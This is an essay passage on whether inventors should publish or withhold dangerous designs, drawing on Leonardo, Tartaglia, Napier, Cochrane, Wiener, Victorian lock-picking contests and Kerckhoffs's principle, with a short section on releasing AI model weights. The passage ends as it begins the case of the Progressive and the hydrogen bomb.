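# Publishing or withholding a dangerous design when its likely users are not trusted

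## What it means to withhold a design because of its likely users

Inventors and scientists with no trade secret to protect have sometimes withheld a dangerous design because they expected other people to do harm with it. Leonardo da Vinci gave that reason in the Codex Leicester, a notebook largely about water that he filled between about 1506 and 1510. He wrote that he had a method of remaining under water but would neither publish nor divulge it "by reason of the evil nature of men", who would use it to sink ships with the people in them. Jean Paul Richter, who edited *The Notebooks of Leonardo da Vinci* in 1880, counted this refusal as the twenty-seventh of 39 topics listed on one leaf.

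In the longer extract that Richter headed *Methods of staying and moving in water*, Leonardo added that he would share other devices because there was no danger in them. The diver breathes through a tube, and bags or cork hold its mouth above the water. Leonardo did not explain why that made the tube safe, but presumably a lookout would see it approaching.

How much Leonardo claimed for the secret method depends on the translation. In Edward MacCurdy's English version, which appears in *Discovering da Vinci's Warfare*, Leonardo says he can stay under water for as long as he can go without food. In Richter's, he keeps two secrets, the method and how long he can go without food. The Italian text, quoted in *Trovo modo da offendere e difendere* (Versiero, 2014), favours MacCurdy. That would mean staying under water for days, far longer than a diver could breathe from any bag of air he could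 carry, so the method may well not have worked, but Leonardo's reason for withholding it does not depend on whether it did.

### Four motives for secrecy

Leonardo had earlier written about underwater attack as a way to make money. A sheet of the Codex Atlanticus, the collection of his papers in Milan, has notes for a raid by divers on an enemy fleet. At the top he wrote: "Do not impart your knowledge and you will excel alone." He wanted a simple youth as the diver and a diving dress stitched at home. The raiders would stop the captains' galleys and sink the others, but only after an agreement that half the ransom would go to the inventor without deduction. On a related sheet he reminded himself to have a bag ready for the mouth, "for was not this your secret?" This may be the best surviving clue to what he later withheld. Vezzosi and Sabato, in *Codex Atlanticus, 909v*, contrast the jealousy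 of the ransom notes with the "ethical sense of secrecy" of the Codex Leicester.

Nobody is sure how many years separate Leonardo's notes on the raid from his refusal. MacCurdy placed the raid in Venice in early 1500, because the notes name a Manetti as the recipient of the ransom, and the Venetian senate had just sent an Alvise Manetti to negotiate with the Turks over prisoners. Lombardia Beni Culturali's *Scafandro per palombaro*, the catalogue entry for a museum model of the diving suit, dates the drawing to between 1480 and 1495, though it too gives the Turkish fleet as the probable target. Other historians, according to Atlas Obscura's *Leonardo da Vinci Designed a Nightmare Scuba Suit*, suspect that Leonardo drew the suit while working in Milan and meant it for use against Venice. The earlier dates would give him longer to change his mind. If MacCurdy is right, Leonardo was nearly fifty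 when he wrote the notes, and he wrote the refusal within about ten years.

Leonardo gave the breathing tube's safety, not its small value, as his reason for sharing it, which suggests that he had not merely found a nicer reason for an old habit of secrecy. The gift itself is weaker evidence, since someone guarding a valuable secret might also give away an inferior device. Nor had he turned against weapons in general. Around 1490 he drafted a preface to a treatise on war, which Versiero considers central to his political thought. In it he offered means of attack and defence to people besieged by "ambitious tyrants", so that they could keep their good and just lords. His objection in the Codex Leicester is consistent with that preface if he was objecting to the people who would end up with the method. Versiero reviews several other explanations scholars have proposed, including a distinction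 between fair and unfair ways of fighting and the example of Archimedes, who in Plutarch's account left no record of his war machines. Versiero himself traces the refusal to a deep pessimism about human nature.

Four motives are at work in these notes, and they come apart when one asks what would persuade the inventor to talk.

An inventor who keeps a secret for profit will reveal it once someone pays or the law protects the invention. Vezzosi and Sabato give the example of Filippo Brunelleschi, who in 1421 asked the government of Florence to protect his design for a boat that carried marble from Carrara. Leonardo's half of the ransom is another example of secrecy for profit.

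Some researchers keep a discovery secret to protect their priority, meaning the credit for making it first. They fear that a rival will finish before them, so they stay silent until the credit is secure, and then they usually want everyone to read the work. Leonardo's "You will excel alone" is close to this motive, although he seems to have wanted his lead to last.

A state that seeks military advantage shares a design with its own forces and hides it from its enemies. Leonardo also understood that motive. In a note of about 1500 to 1505 that Versiero quotes, he imagined an inventor giving the Romans the secret of the most powerful cannon possible, and wondered what reward could match such a benefit.

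In the Codex Leicester, the motive for withholding a design is distrust of its users. Here, "misuse-motivated withholding" means secrecy based on such distrust. Offering the inventor money or credit does not end such secrecy, but a safer version of the device might, and so might a reader whom the inventor has reason to trust. It differs from military secrecy in that the inventor may also distrust their own government.

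In practice, the motives for withholding a design are mixed. A company that keeps an AI system to itself for fear of misuse also keeps it from its competitors, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive mattered more.

### Dual-use designs and their likely users

A design is dual-use if people can use it both for good and for serious harm. Leonardo's breathing tube qualifies, despite his assurance. He drew one in the Codex Arundel, another of his notebooks. Google Arts & Culture's *Leonardo the hydraulic engineer* explains that he meant it to let a sailor mend a hole in a ship's side at sea, but also foresaw a military use. The definition requires serious harm because almost any tool can hurt someone, and a label that also covered kitchen knives would not help anyone decide whether to publish a design.

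The likely users of a design are the people who would actually obtain and use it if it were published. They are seldom the readers an author has in mind. Leonardo blamed "men" in general, but few private criminals around 1500 could have attacked a fleet with trained divers. The people with the money and motive to do so were princes, republics and their captains, who also hired engineers like him. Likely users therefore include governments and armies as well as criminals and terrorists. The mathematician Norbert Wiener distrusted such official users, and after the Second World War he refused a request for a paper useful for building guided missiles.

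### Levels of disclosure

There are several steps between silence and full publication. The breathing tube can illustrate all of them because it gives nobody today a dangerous idea. *Flotation, Walking on Water, and Diving Under the Sea* (Innocenzi, 2019) reproduces Leonardo's notes in the Codex Arundel, which are the source of the construction details.

| Level | What the reader receives | The breathing tube |
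|---|---|---|
| Possibility | The news that something can be done | With an instrument, people can stay under water for some time |
| Principle | How it works, in outline | Air comes down a tube whose mouth floats on cork or bags |
| Full design | Everything a competent reader needs to reproduce it | Lengths of cane, joined with a double layer of leather; tempered wire inside the joints, so that the water cannot squeeze them shut; a bag to catch anything that falls in; a first trial with short tubes of pasted paper |
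| Working tool | The thing itself | A finished tube, ready for a sailor to use |

For dangerous designs, full publication begins with the release of the full design. Each step down the table reduces the skill and time a reader needs. Someone who knows only that a breathing tube is possible has to invent one. A leather worker with Leonardo's notes could probably make one, and a sailor who receives the finished tube doesn't need to know why the wire is there.

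Leonardo stopped at the top row with his secret method, but he revealed more than that it was possible. He told readers roughly how long the method was supposed to work and named the use he feared, which was breaking ships open from below. Whether that was careless depends on where the danger lies. *Types of information hazards* collects definitions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2011. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which can create a risk even without a detailed specification. An attention hazard arises when pointing to a potent idea raises the risk, even if the idea is already known. An author who faces a data hazard can explain the principle and leave out the data, but this does not help against an idea hazard. A public refusal that names the feared use may itself do part of the damage.

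Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe a similar range for AI research, from basic results and insights through detailed results, code, datasets and trained networks to easy-to-use tools. They note that a publication without code or practical tools is harder for unskilled attackers to apply, but also harder for unskilled defenders. They also warn that a publication often prompts other people to do the further work that makes it easy to apply. This warning applies well beyond AI. An author who releases only a principle can't be sure that others won't develop it into something easy to use within a year.

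### AI model weights

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large calculation. Text goes in as numbers, the numbers pass through many layers of multiplication and addition, and the result is a prediction of what should come next. The weights are the numbers the model multiplies by, and a large model has billions of them. A training program starts with random weights and adjusts them little by little, over enormous quantities of text, until the predictions are good. The model's abilities are stored in the weights, while the code that runs them is short by comparison and much of it is standard. Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing power, but copying the finished weights takes almost none.

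Most people use such models through a service. The weights stay on the company's computers, and the company can refuse requests, keep records or close accounts. When a developer publishes the weights of a model, making it "open-weight", anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately and train it further, for example so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall the copies. Publishing the weights therefore belongs to the last level of disclosure, the working tool, although running a large model still takes some skill and equipment. Unusually for that level, the tool can be released without the design. A company may publish the weights but keep its training data and methods secret, so that recipients can use the model but cannot build another. In February 2019, as Shevlane and Dafoe recount, OpenAI held back the weights of the larger versions of GPT-2, a program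 that wrote plausible text, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. In 2026 developers and governments were still arguing about open weights for far more capable models.

### Three answers and the questions that divide them

People who have a dangerous design and do not trust its likely users have responded in three ways. Some have withheld the design, as Leonardo did. Others have published it in full because they believed secrecy fails or does more harm than openness. A third group has released part of it. They may publish the principle without the data, use a staged release and watch for harm between stages, or use managed access, which gives the details only to vetted people.

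People who disagree about whether to withhold a design often agree on how bad its misuse would be. One of the three questions that divide them is whether the likely users would get the design anyway. In what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, an attacker works out the design alone or learns it from other attackers, so withholding it prevents little. Leonardo noted, in a passage that Innocenzi quotes, that pearl fishers in the Indian sea already used a diving apparatus of leather and hoops, with glass for the eyes. Others therefore knew some of the art before he had anything to hide, though they may not have known a method that left no trace at the surface.

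People also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from the knowledge, which Shevlane and Dafoe call its offence-defence balance. A software company that learns of a flaw can often repair it within weeks, but a captain who learned how Leonardo's divers breathed would still have had a vulnerable wooden hull. Shevlane and Dafoe add that this balance covers only security. Publication also helps science and the economy and gives civilians some control over research, and those benefits could outweigh a loss in security.

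Another question is who should decide whether to withhold a design. Leonardo decided alone, in a private notebook, and no one could check his estimate of the danger or his motive. An inventor may know the design best but still judge poorly how navies and rulers would use it. A government knows more about its enemies, but it may want the weapon for itself.

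## The case for withholding, as weapon designers made it

Leonardo explained his secrecy in a few lines of a notebook but left no argument for it. Niccolò Tartaglia, John Napier, Thomas Cochrane and Norbert Wiener left more material. Between the 1530s and the 1940s, each of them withheld, or reportedly withheld, something that could kill people, and together they supply most of the case for doing so.

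The strongest case for withholding starts from the fact that a designer can usually publish a withheld design later but cannot recall a published one. A designer who publishes also cannot choose who reads the design. If the main use of a design is killing, and the designer has good reason to distrust the people best able to build it, publishing it is likely to lead to deaths that the designer could have prevented, or at least postponed, by doing nothing. The designer can also withhold it without anyone else's agreement.

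### Tartaglia burns his gunnery papers

Tartaglia was a mathematician from Brescia. French troops sacked the city in 1512, when he was a boy, and he came away with a facial wound and a speech defect. The Museum of the History of Science traces his adopted surname, "stammerer", to that injury. In 1531, in Verona, an elderly gunner asked him how to aim a cannon for the longest range. Tartaglia had never fired a gun, but he worked out that the barrel should point 45 degrees above the horizon. The next year two other gunners bet on the same question. The shot fired at Tartaglia's angle went 1,972 perches of six feet each, and the shot fired at 30 degrees went 1,872.

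Tartaglia went on to study how range changes with elevation, how to hit one target along two different paths, and how to make incendiaries, but then he gave up the work. He told the story in the dedication of *Nova scientia* (1537), the book that founded the mathematical study of ballistics. *Metallurgy, Ballistics and Epistemic Instruments* (Valleriani 2013) gives an English translation. Tartaglia wrote that one day it struck him that perfecting such an art was "a reproachful, vituperative and cruel thing". He thought it harmed his neighbour and might destroy the human species, especially Christians, because they were always at war with one another. He tore up and burned his calculations. Many people appealed to friendship or offered a reward for what he still remembered, and he refused them all.

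He turned down payment, which suggests that he was not guarding a trade secret. He distrusted the gunners of every Christian state, including his own. He also thought that the work deserved heavy punishment from God, so he had reason to fear for himself as well as for the victims.

By 1537 he saw "the wolf", meaning the Ottomans, about to break into the flock, and he now thought it wrong to keep his knowledge hidden. He resolved to share it with every Christian, partly in writing and partly by word of mouth. He also regretted having stopped his work, because he was sure that continuing would have given him something better to offer. His regret shows how a designer who gives up a line of work for fear of some users may leave others, whom the designer would want to help, worse prepared.

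Even then, Tartaglia published only three of the five books he had promised. They covered the motion of projectiles and measuring distances by eye. The fourth was to contain firing tables, and the fifth was to cover incendiaries. He kept these two out of print for "several reasons" that he did not give, but offered them by hand or in conversation to the Duke of Urbino, who commanded the Venetian forces, and to the duke's gunners. Withholding them makes sense as a precaution, since a gunner could use a firing table without following the mathematics, but it would make equal sense if he had not finished them.

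The restriction did not last. Tartaglia discussed some of the missing subjects in another printed book in 1546. He died in 1557, and a printer reprinted *Nova scientia* the next year. Valleriani (2013), in *The 1558 Print Run of the Nova scientia and Its Translation*, infers from the number of surviving copies that this printing did the most to spread Tartaglia's ballistics. Any Christian gunner could now use the book against other Christians, which was the harm Tartaglia had burned his papers to avoid. An Ottoman agent could presumably buy a copy in Venice.

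The evidence that Tartaglia burned his papers is his own account, in a dedicatory letter to a general whose favour he wanted. By saying he had destroyed them, he also advertised their value. He may well have been telling the truth, but the letter is better evidence of how he thought a respectable inventor should feel than of what he burned.

### A deathbed story about John Napier

John Napier (1550–1617), the Scottish landowner who invented logarithms, drew up a list of inventions for war in 1596, when a Spanish invasion still seemed possible. The list reached Anthony Bacon, the brother of the philosopher Francis Bacon, and Molland (2004) quotes from it in *Napier, John, of Merchiston*. Two of the devices were burning mirrors for use against ships. The third was a piece of artillery whose shot would range over a whole chosen area, instead of flying in a line, and kill everyone inside it.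 The fourth was a round, musket-proof metal chariot from which soldiers could fire through small holes. Napier also mentioned "devises of sayling under water", according to Futility Closet's *Future Tense*. He described what the machines would do but hardly anything about how they would work. The list is well documented, and Napier was offering the weapons to his own side.

The story of Napier's refusal comes from Sir Thomas Urquhart, a Scottish writer best known for translating Rabelais. In *The Jewel* (1652), Urquhart wrote that Napier tested the artillery on a large plain in Scotland and killed many cattle and sheep, some of them a mile apart. In his account, an old friend begged Napier at the start of his final illness to explain the machine, for the honour of his family and his own lasting fame. Napier answered that people already had too many devices for destroying one another. He would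 gladly have reduced the number, but human malice made that impossible, so he would at least not add to it.

Napier's reply is a better argument than Leonardo's. He takes responsibility only for what he would add to the world's weapons, and does not claim that his silence will make the world safe. He treats the number of weapons that already exist as a reason not to add another, though someone else might conclude that one more would make no difference. The offer of fame does not sway him, nor should it if his motive is distrust of the users.

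The story is very weak as historical evidence. Urquhart was a child when Napier died, wrote 35 years later and passed the story on as common report. He meant *The Jewel* partly as a defence of Scotland's honour, which gave him a reason to make Scottish inventors look both brilliant and good. The critic Denton Fox, quoted in The Universe of Discourse's *More about Sir Thomas Urquhart* (2020), observed that what is known of Urquhart's early life comes mostly from Urquhart and is "therefore not likely to be true". Fox was writing about Urquhart's account of himself, not of Napier, but a biographical dictionary reproduced in Electric Scotland's *Urquhart, (Sir) Thomas* calls everything he wrote apart from his translation of Rabelais "extravagantly absurd", and lists *The Jewel* first.

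No gun of Napier's time could have killed herds scattered over a mile in every direction, so the trial almost certainly did not happen, and he probably had no working weapon to keep secret. He might still have refused a friend who believed the rumour. Futility Closet's summary of the 1596 list confuses the record further by including artillery able to clear a field four miles around. The four miles come from Urquhart, and the passage Molland quotes from the list gives no distance.

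If the story of Napier's refusal is partly true, he changed his mind in the opposite direction from Tartaglia, who withheld first and disclosed later. Napier offered his weapons when Spain threatened and refused to explain one in 1617, long after England and Scotland had come under one king and made peace with Spain. Both men would then have been most willing to disclose when they feared an invader more than they feared their own side.

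### Cochrane's secret war plans

Thomas Cochrane, later tenth Earl of Dundonald, was a British naval officer who sent ships packed with gunpowder against a French fleet in 1809. HistoryNet describes two weapons he later proposed to the Prince Regent: an improved explosion ship, which he called a "temporary mortar", and a "sulphur ship" or "stink vessel", whose fumes the wind would carry over the enemy's defences. Stephenson's *Stink Vessels* treats the sulphur ship as an early plan for chemical warfare. A bibliography from the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies dates the Admiralty's rejection of the sulphur plan to 1811, but the proposals and officers' comments in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Various papers and correspondence from Lord Cochrane, mainly from 1812* are mostly from a year later.

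Cochrane wanted to share his plans fully with his government and keep them secret from everyone else. When Lord Melville, who headed the Admiralty, agreed to an attack on the French port of Toulon "on a small scale", Cochrane refused. By his own account, quoted in The Spectator, a small attack would only have taught the enemy how to mount a large one against Britain. In 1846, when war with France again seemed close, three officers examined the plans and advised against even experimenting, because experiments risked publicity.

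Eight years later Britain was at war with Russia, and Cochrane, now in his late seventies, offered to use the plan against the fortress of Kronstadt. A secret Admiralty committee consulted the scientist Michael Faraday. He replied in *Faraday to Thomas Byam Martin 7 August 1854* that the plan was "correct in theory", but that he had too few facts to say whether it would work on the scale proposed. He added that defenders who knew what was coming could protect themselves with respirators. The committee recommended against the plan, and the First Lord of the Admiralty agreed. The details were not published until 1908.

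Cochrane's motive was mostly military secrecy, so his example is imperfect evidence for withholding a design to prevent misuse. But he had little reason to be loyal after the navy dismissed him in 1814, and he apparently did not give the plan to Chile, Brazil or Greece when he commanded their fleets. He also understood that using any dangerous design reveals much of it, as does testing it in public. A designer who gives a design to a single trusted user therefore has to trust that user never to use it, or accept that others will learn from the result.

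The same caution meant that nobody knew whether the design worked. After more than forty years of secrecy, Faraday, one of Britain's leading chemists, had almost no evidence by which to judge it. Cochrane's case is much better documented than Napier's, because the proposals, official comments and Faraday's letter all survive, although the story of the exchange over Toulon comes from Cochrane's own later account.

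### Wiener refuses to send a paper

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had worked on an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War. After the war a researcher at a large aircraft company, who was working on guided missiles, asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for a government defence committee. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter in January 1947. Of all these refusals it is the best attested, since the text is public and in the author's own words. It also contains the fullest argument. Wiener (1947), in *A Scientist Rebels*, reasoned roughly as follows:

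1. By custom, scholars give scientific information to anyone who seriously asks for it.
2. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed that giving information is not always innocent, so scientists have to reconsider the custom.
3. As the world now stands, anyone who spreads information about a weapon makes it practically certain that someone will use it.
4. The scientists who built the atomic bomb ended by giving unlimited power to the people they were "least inclined to trust" with it.
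5. Guided missiles can only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and they do nothing to protect civilians at home.
6. A scientist who does not want to take part in killing defenceless people must therefore take responsibility for whom he tells.

The people in the fourth step are the military authorities of Wiener's own country, whom he had helped to victory less than two years earlier. Tartaglia stopped distrusting Christian gunners once a common enemy appeared. Wiener either saw no such enemy or did not think one would make American generals safer to arm. He wrote that their possession of missiles would only endanger Americans by encouraging the insolence of the military mind.

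Wiener admitted that he was acting as the censor of his own ideas and that this might sound arbitrary, but he wrote, "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate." He did not defend secrecy in general, and warned that if the wartime rules that kept scientists from talking to one another continued in peacetime, they would make scientists wholly irresponsible and eventually kill science. Official secrecy also gave research to the armed forces, the readers he wanted to keep out, while hiding it from the public and other scientists.

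Two of Wiener's premises are too strong. Armed forces also use guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and other missiles, and some of those have protected civilians. Knowledge of nuclear weapons has spread to several more states, yet none has used one in war since 1945. Wiener's argument would still hold if harmful use were only likely and the designer could see who would be responsible for it. But a designer who argues from likelihoods also has to count the defensive uses, and Wiener did not count any.

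He admitted that this refusal would achieve little. The paper belonged to a government body, and he told his correspondent to apply there. The company could get it with enough effort, so he was protesting only "pro forma". He was glad that the paper was hard to find, because that gave him an occasion to raise the moral question. His promise about future work had more practical weight, since he did not expect to publish anything further that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He circulated the letter so that other scientists could make their own decisions.

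Wiener's position led him to turn down research grants from the Department of Defense, but missile development continued without him. Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017) follows the historian Ronald Kline in linking this refusal to his loss of influence. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the 1950s, American cybernetics was based in two laboratories with military funding, and MIT chose Jerome Wiesner, not Wiener, to head its own cybernetics unit.

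In his 1956 autobiography, Wiener described a decision to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity". He meant to make the dangers public, but was still unwilling to hand over designs. In 1949, for example, he had warned the head of the American car workers' union that automation could cause mass unemployment. A designer can withhold a method and still warn people about its likely effects on them, though the warning may draw attention to the method, a risk Leonardo also took.

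### Responsibility for what other people do

All these designers assumed they would share the blame for what others did with their work. That assumption needs defending, because a gunner chooses to fire and a general chooses the target, while the mathematician may be hundreds of miles away or dead.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained that when one person creates an opportunity and another freely and deliberately uses it to do harm, courts usually treat the second person as the cause. On this view, the designer of a weapon has not killed anyone. The principle is attractive for research, because a chemist who had to answer for what every possible reader did could hardly publish at all.

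It has exceptions, however, even in law. In the English case of Stansbie v Troman (1948), a decorator went out to buy wallpaper and left his client's house unlocked. A thief walked in and took some jewellery, and the court made the decorator pay. The thief had acted freely, but locking the door would have guarded against theft. The decorator's carelessness did not make the thief less guilty. One person's blame need not reduce another's, so a general's full responsibility for a massacre does not by itself clear the designer of the gun.

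Whether the designer is like the decorator depends on whether designers have a duty to take care, and philosophers who write about dual-use research have mostly based that duty on what a scientist can foresee. Heather Douglas, in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), argued that scientists have the same general responsibilities as other people. They are reckless if they knowingly run an unreasonable risk of harm, and negligent if they fail to see a risk they should have seen. Whether a risk is reasonable depends partly on the good the work may do. *Taking Due Care* (2008), by Frida Kuhlau and colleagues, applied a similar standard to the life sciences. It argued that biologists can't reasonably be made responsible for preventing bioterrorism as such, but can reasonably be expected to guard against harm that is foreseeable and highly probable.

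This standard supports withholding when the likely users are known and their intentions are plain. It also makes the duty to withhold depend on what withholding would achieve. If the aircraft company could get Wiener's paper from a government office, sending a copy would have saved the company perhaps a few weeks of effort and done little extra harm, so the argument from consequences is very weak.

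The argument from complicity still applies when the paper is available elsewhere, because the objection is to taking part. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it even when their own share makes no difference to the outcome. He discussed the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed away. In his view, that did not excuse any crew. Wiener used the same idea when he declined to "participate" in bombing.

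Complicity, though, requires taking part in someone else's project. An expert who sends a paper to a missile builder, knowing what it is for, comes close to doing that. Someone who publishes the same paper in a journal has not adopted any reader's plan, even if one reader is building missiles. Kutz's argument therefore fits Wiener's refusal of a request much better than Leonardo's refusal to publish. The case against full publication has to rest mainly on foreseeable harm, which depends on factual questions about who will read the design and what they could do without it.

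### Clean hands and prevented harm

Wiener's letter soon drew criticism from the left in *Labor Action*, an American Trotskyist newspaper, where James Fenwick wrote about it in March and April 1947. In *Pure Science*, Fenwick (1947) praised Wiener for "a moral firmness rare in these times" and thought most other American scientists were enjoying their new salaries too much to care. He called Wiener's refusal honourable but "of limited utility".

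The most awkward objection for Wiener is Fenwick's argument that nobody can tell which discoveries will prove militarily useful, so a scientist who suppresses some of them seems bound to suppress all new data. Wiener had invited this objection by promising to hold back any work that "may" do damage. He could have avoided it by adopting a narrower test, such as that of Kuhlau and colleagues. A paper written for a defence committee and requested by a missile builder has a foreseeable use, whereas a theorem in pure mathematics usually does not. The narrower test would let some dangerous work through because foresight is imperfect, but this would not make Wiener's position contradictory.

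Fenwick also asked how anyone could condemn missiles but tolerate the area bombing of cities, or think it wrong to kill a civilian but acceptable to kill a conscript. If this is inconsistent, Wiener could fix it as easily by refusing more work as by refusing less.

Fenwick then denied that Wiener could blame the military for misusing science, because scientists, including Einstein, had drawn the armed forces' attention to nuclear fission and pushed the atomic programme through despite official short-sightedness. This is a fair criticism of scientists as a group, but it is hard to reconcile with Fenwick's main conclusion that individual refusals achieve nothing. If a few scientists could start the programme by speaking up, then it at least sometimes matters whether scientists speak.

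Fenwick's best point was that research had become collective, and only big business and the state could now pay for it. Harvard, MIT and Columbia alone had received more than $200 million in wartime research contracts. Fenwick thought others could fill the gap left by one mathematician who withdrew, so Wiener had made "a brave but utopian gesture". His remedy was socialism, which he thought would remove the causes of modern war. One can reject the remedy and still accept the diagnosis, which is supported by what happened to cybernetics in the 1950s.

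Wiener's defenders can grant all this and still hold that he was right to refuse. Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument of this kind in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In his example, an older colleague offers George, an unemployed chemist with a family, a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but the colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the work with more zeal. Someone who counts only results should therefore tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do, and that George cannot treat his deepest convictions as one more item in a calculation that other people's plans have largely settled.

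Wiener's refusal is easier to defend than George's would be, because George's replacement would make things worse, while Wiener's correspondent only had to write to a different office. There was also some hope that other scientists would follow Wiener's example. Technology and Society presents later movements as carrying on his legacy, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, which two MIT physicists founded in 1969. However, a shared outlook does not prove that his letter had much influence on them.

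Williams recognised that this defence has limits. In a companion example, soldiers will execute twenty captives unless a traveller named Jim shoots one himself, in which case they will spare the other nineteen. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot. A wish to avoid personal involvement in wrongdoing can justify turning down work when little depends on the refusal, but it is much harder to defend when other people will die as a result.

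Designers who withhold a weapon can overlook the difference between avoiding guilt and preventing harm, because silence often seems to do both. Tartaglia may have believed he was doing both when he burned his papers. Once he expected an Ottoman attack, he thought his silence might lead to the deaths of the people he had been trying to protect, so he sent three books to the printer.

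## The case for publishing in full

Supporters of full publication believe, as Tartaglia came to, that withholding a design can be more dangerous than publishing it. Some argue that secrecy protects careless makers and leaves their customers at risk. Others argue that citizens cannot judge a policy if its technical basis is kept from them, or that secrecy gives too much power to whoever holds the design. These arguments depend on different facts, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

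### Hobbs and the unpickable locks

For decades the London firm of Bramah displayed a padlock in its Piccadilly window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. Its rival Chubb sold a "detector lock" meant to reveal any attempt to pick it. Alfred Hobbs, who represented the American lockmakers Day & Newell at London's Great Exhibition of 1851, opened both. On 22 July, in front of eleven witnesses, he picked a Chubb lock on a strong-room door in Westminster in 25 minutes. The Bramah padlock took him 51 hours over sixteen days.

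Bramah protested that no burglar would get sixteen days alone with a lock. But the firm had staked its reputation on a padlock that nobody had looked inside for a long time. When it took the padlock apart, it found that it was worse made than the locks it had been selling for years.

*Fraser's Magazine* complained in 1852 that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", but admitted that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, though luckily few people had noticed. In 1853, Hobbs and Dodd defended open discussion in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, which Charles Tomlinson edited and which people often quote under his name. Its first chapter argues that thieves already know more about their trade than any book could teach them, and that honest people need to hear about a weak lock because dishonest people will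 probably be the first to exploit it. It gives the example of a report on how London dairies adulterated milk. Timid readers feared that the report would teach milkmen to cheat, but the milkmen already knew how, so it informed only their customers. The chapter adds that criticism makes inventors work harder.

Some evidence supports that last claim. Years before Hobbs arrived, a man advertised that he could open Bramah locks for people who had lost their keys, and within weeks one of Bramah's employees devised a change that made the locks harder to pick. After 1851 Chubb brought out three improved designs. But Churchill (2015), in *The spectacle of security*, a history of the lock-picking contests based largely on Chubb's archive, concludes that the contests improved locks less than many people had hoped. Lockmakers used them as advertising and quarrelled over the results, and Hobbs himself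 had a rival lock to sell. One journalist remarked that burglars took little interest, since a jemmy opened an expensive lock as easily as a cheap one. Many households kept old-fashioned locks that a simple hook could open. Hobbs therefore probably did less harm than *Fraser's* feared and less good than Tomlinson expected.

A critic of open discussion can object that thieves may use a published weakness at once, while every owner has to hear of it, believe it and pay for a new lock. Much depends on whether thieves already know the weakness, and Tomlinson's chapter cites no burglary to show that they do. If only a few experts know a method, publishing it may help more thieves than owners.

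Tomlinson's side can reply that the owners were in danger before anyone told them, and that a maker who can count on silence has little reason to pay for repairs. An owner who knows about the weakness can also hire a watchman or move the valuables before a better lock exists. Studies of software flaws and a later dispute over master keys offer better evidence than the events of 1851 on whether these benefits outweigh the added risk.

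The treatise is famous for defending disclosure, but it also contains an early example of managed access. A footnote about Edmund Beckett Denison's new lock warns that a skilled thief with occasional access to the open lock might make a false key by a method that "for obvious reasons, it is not advisable to publish". Denison offered to explain his remedy privately to anyone who wanted to manufacture the lock.

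### Kerckhoffs's principle

Day & Newell's lock shows how a design can be public and still protect its owner. Its key had movable pieces, and the lock opened only when they were in the same arrangement as when it was last locked. In September 1851 Hobbs let a locksmith named Garbutt examine the disassembled lock and gave him a smaller one of the same kind to study. Hobbs then rearranged the key's ten pieces in private and locked the lock. Garbutt had thirty days to open it without the key but was unable to do so.

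There are *n*! ways to arrange *n* pieces, where *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. Six pieces have 720 arrangements, and someone trying one a minute would get through them in twelve hours. Ten pieces have about 3.6 million, which would take about seven years, and fifteen pieces would take about 2.5 million years. These times apply only if there is no shortcut. Hobbs had opened the Bramah padlock by feeling how its parts resisted pressure, not by trying combinations. An inventor working alone can easily miss such a shortcut.

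Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born language teacher in Paris, turned the same idea into a rule for secret writing. A cipher has a general method that all its users must know, and a key, such as a word or number, that they can change. *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) set out six requirements for a military cipher suited to the telegraph. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. An army has to teach the method to many people, and sooner or later one of them will be captured or change sides. Replacing the method could then take months, whereas replacing a key takes minutes. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the principle as "The enemy knows the system," a line quoted in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*.

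Kerckhoffs required that a cipher remain secure even if an enemy captured its design, but he did not require the designer to publish it. The argument for publishing also assumes that outsiders will find flaws the designer missed, which is usually a reasonable expectation. When the American government wanted a new standard cipher in the late 1990s, it published fifteen candidates and invited the world's cryptographers to attack them. If a cipher fails in such a contest, its designers can fix or abandon it before anyone relies on it.

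None of this applies to a weapon. A lock or cipher can keep one small part secret when everyone knows the rest, but a bomb design has no such part, so anyone who has the full design can build the bomb. Finding mistakes in a published cipher helps protect its users, but outside criticism of a published weapon helps make it deadlier. Potential victims sometimes benefit from knowing what to expect, but to prepare respirators against Cochrane's sulphur ships, defenders needed to know only about the fumes, not how to fit out a ship.

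### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

Publishing a weapon design therefore needs some other justification. The best-known attempt to give one reached an American court in 1979.

A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion in a second stage. For nearly thirty years, the American government kept secret how the first stage sets off the second. In 1976 Herbert York, a former head of one of the two American weapons laboratories, published a book arguing that secrecy had prevented any real debate about building the bomb. He admitted that he had to leave out one central technical fact. Howard Morland, a young journalist and Vietnam veteran, read the book. According to Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* (2008), he decided to find that fact himself.

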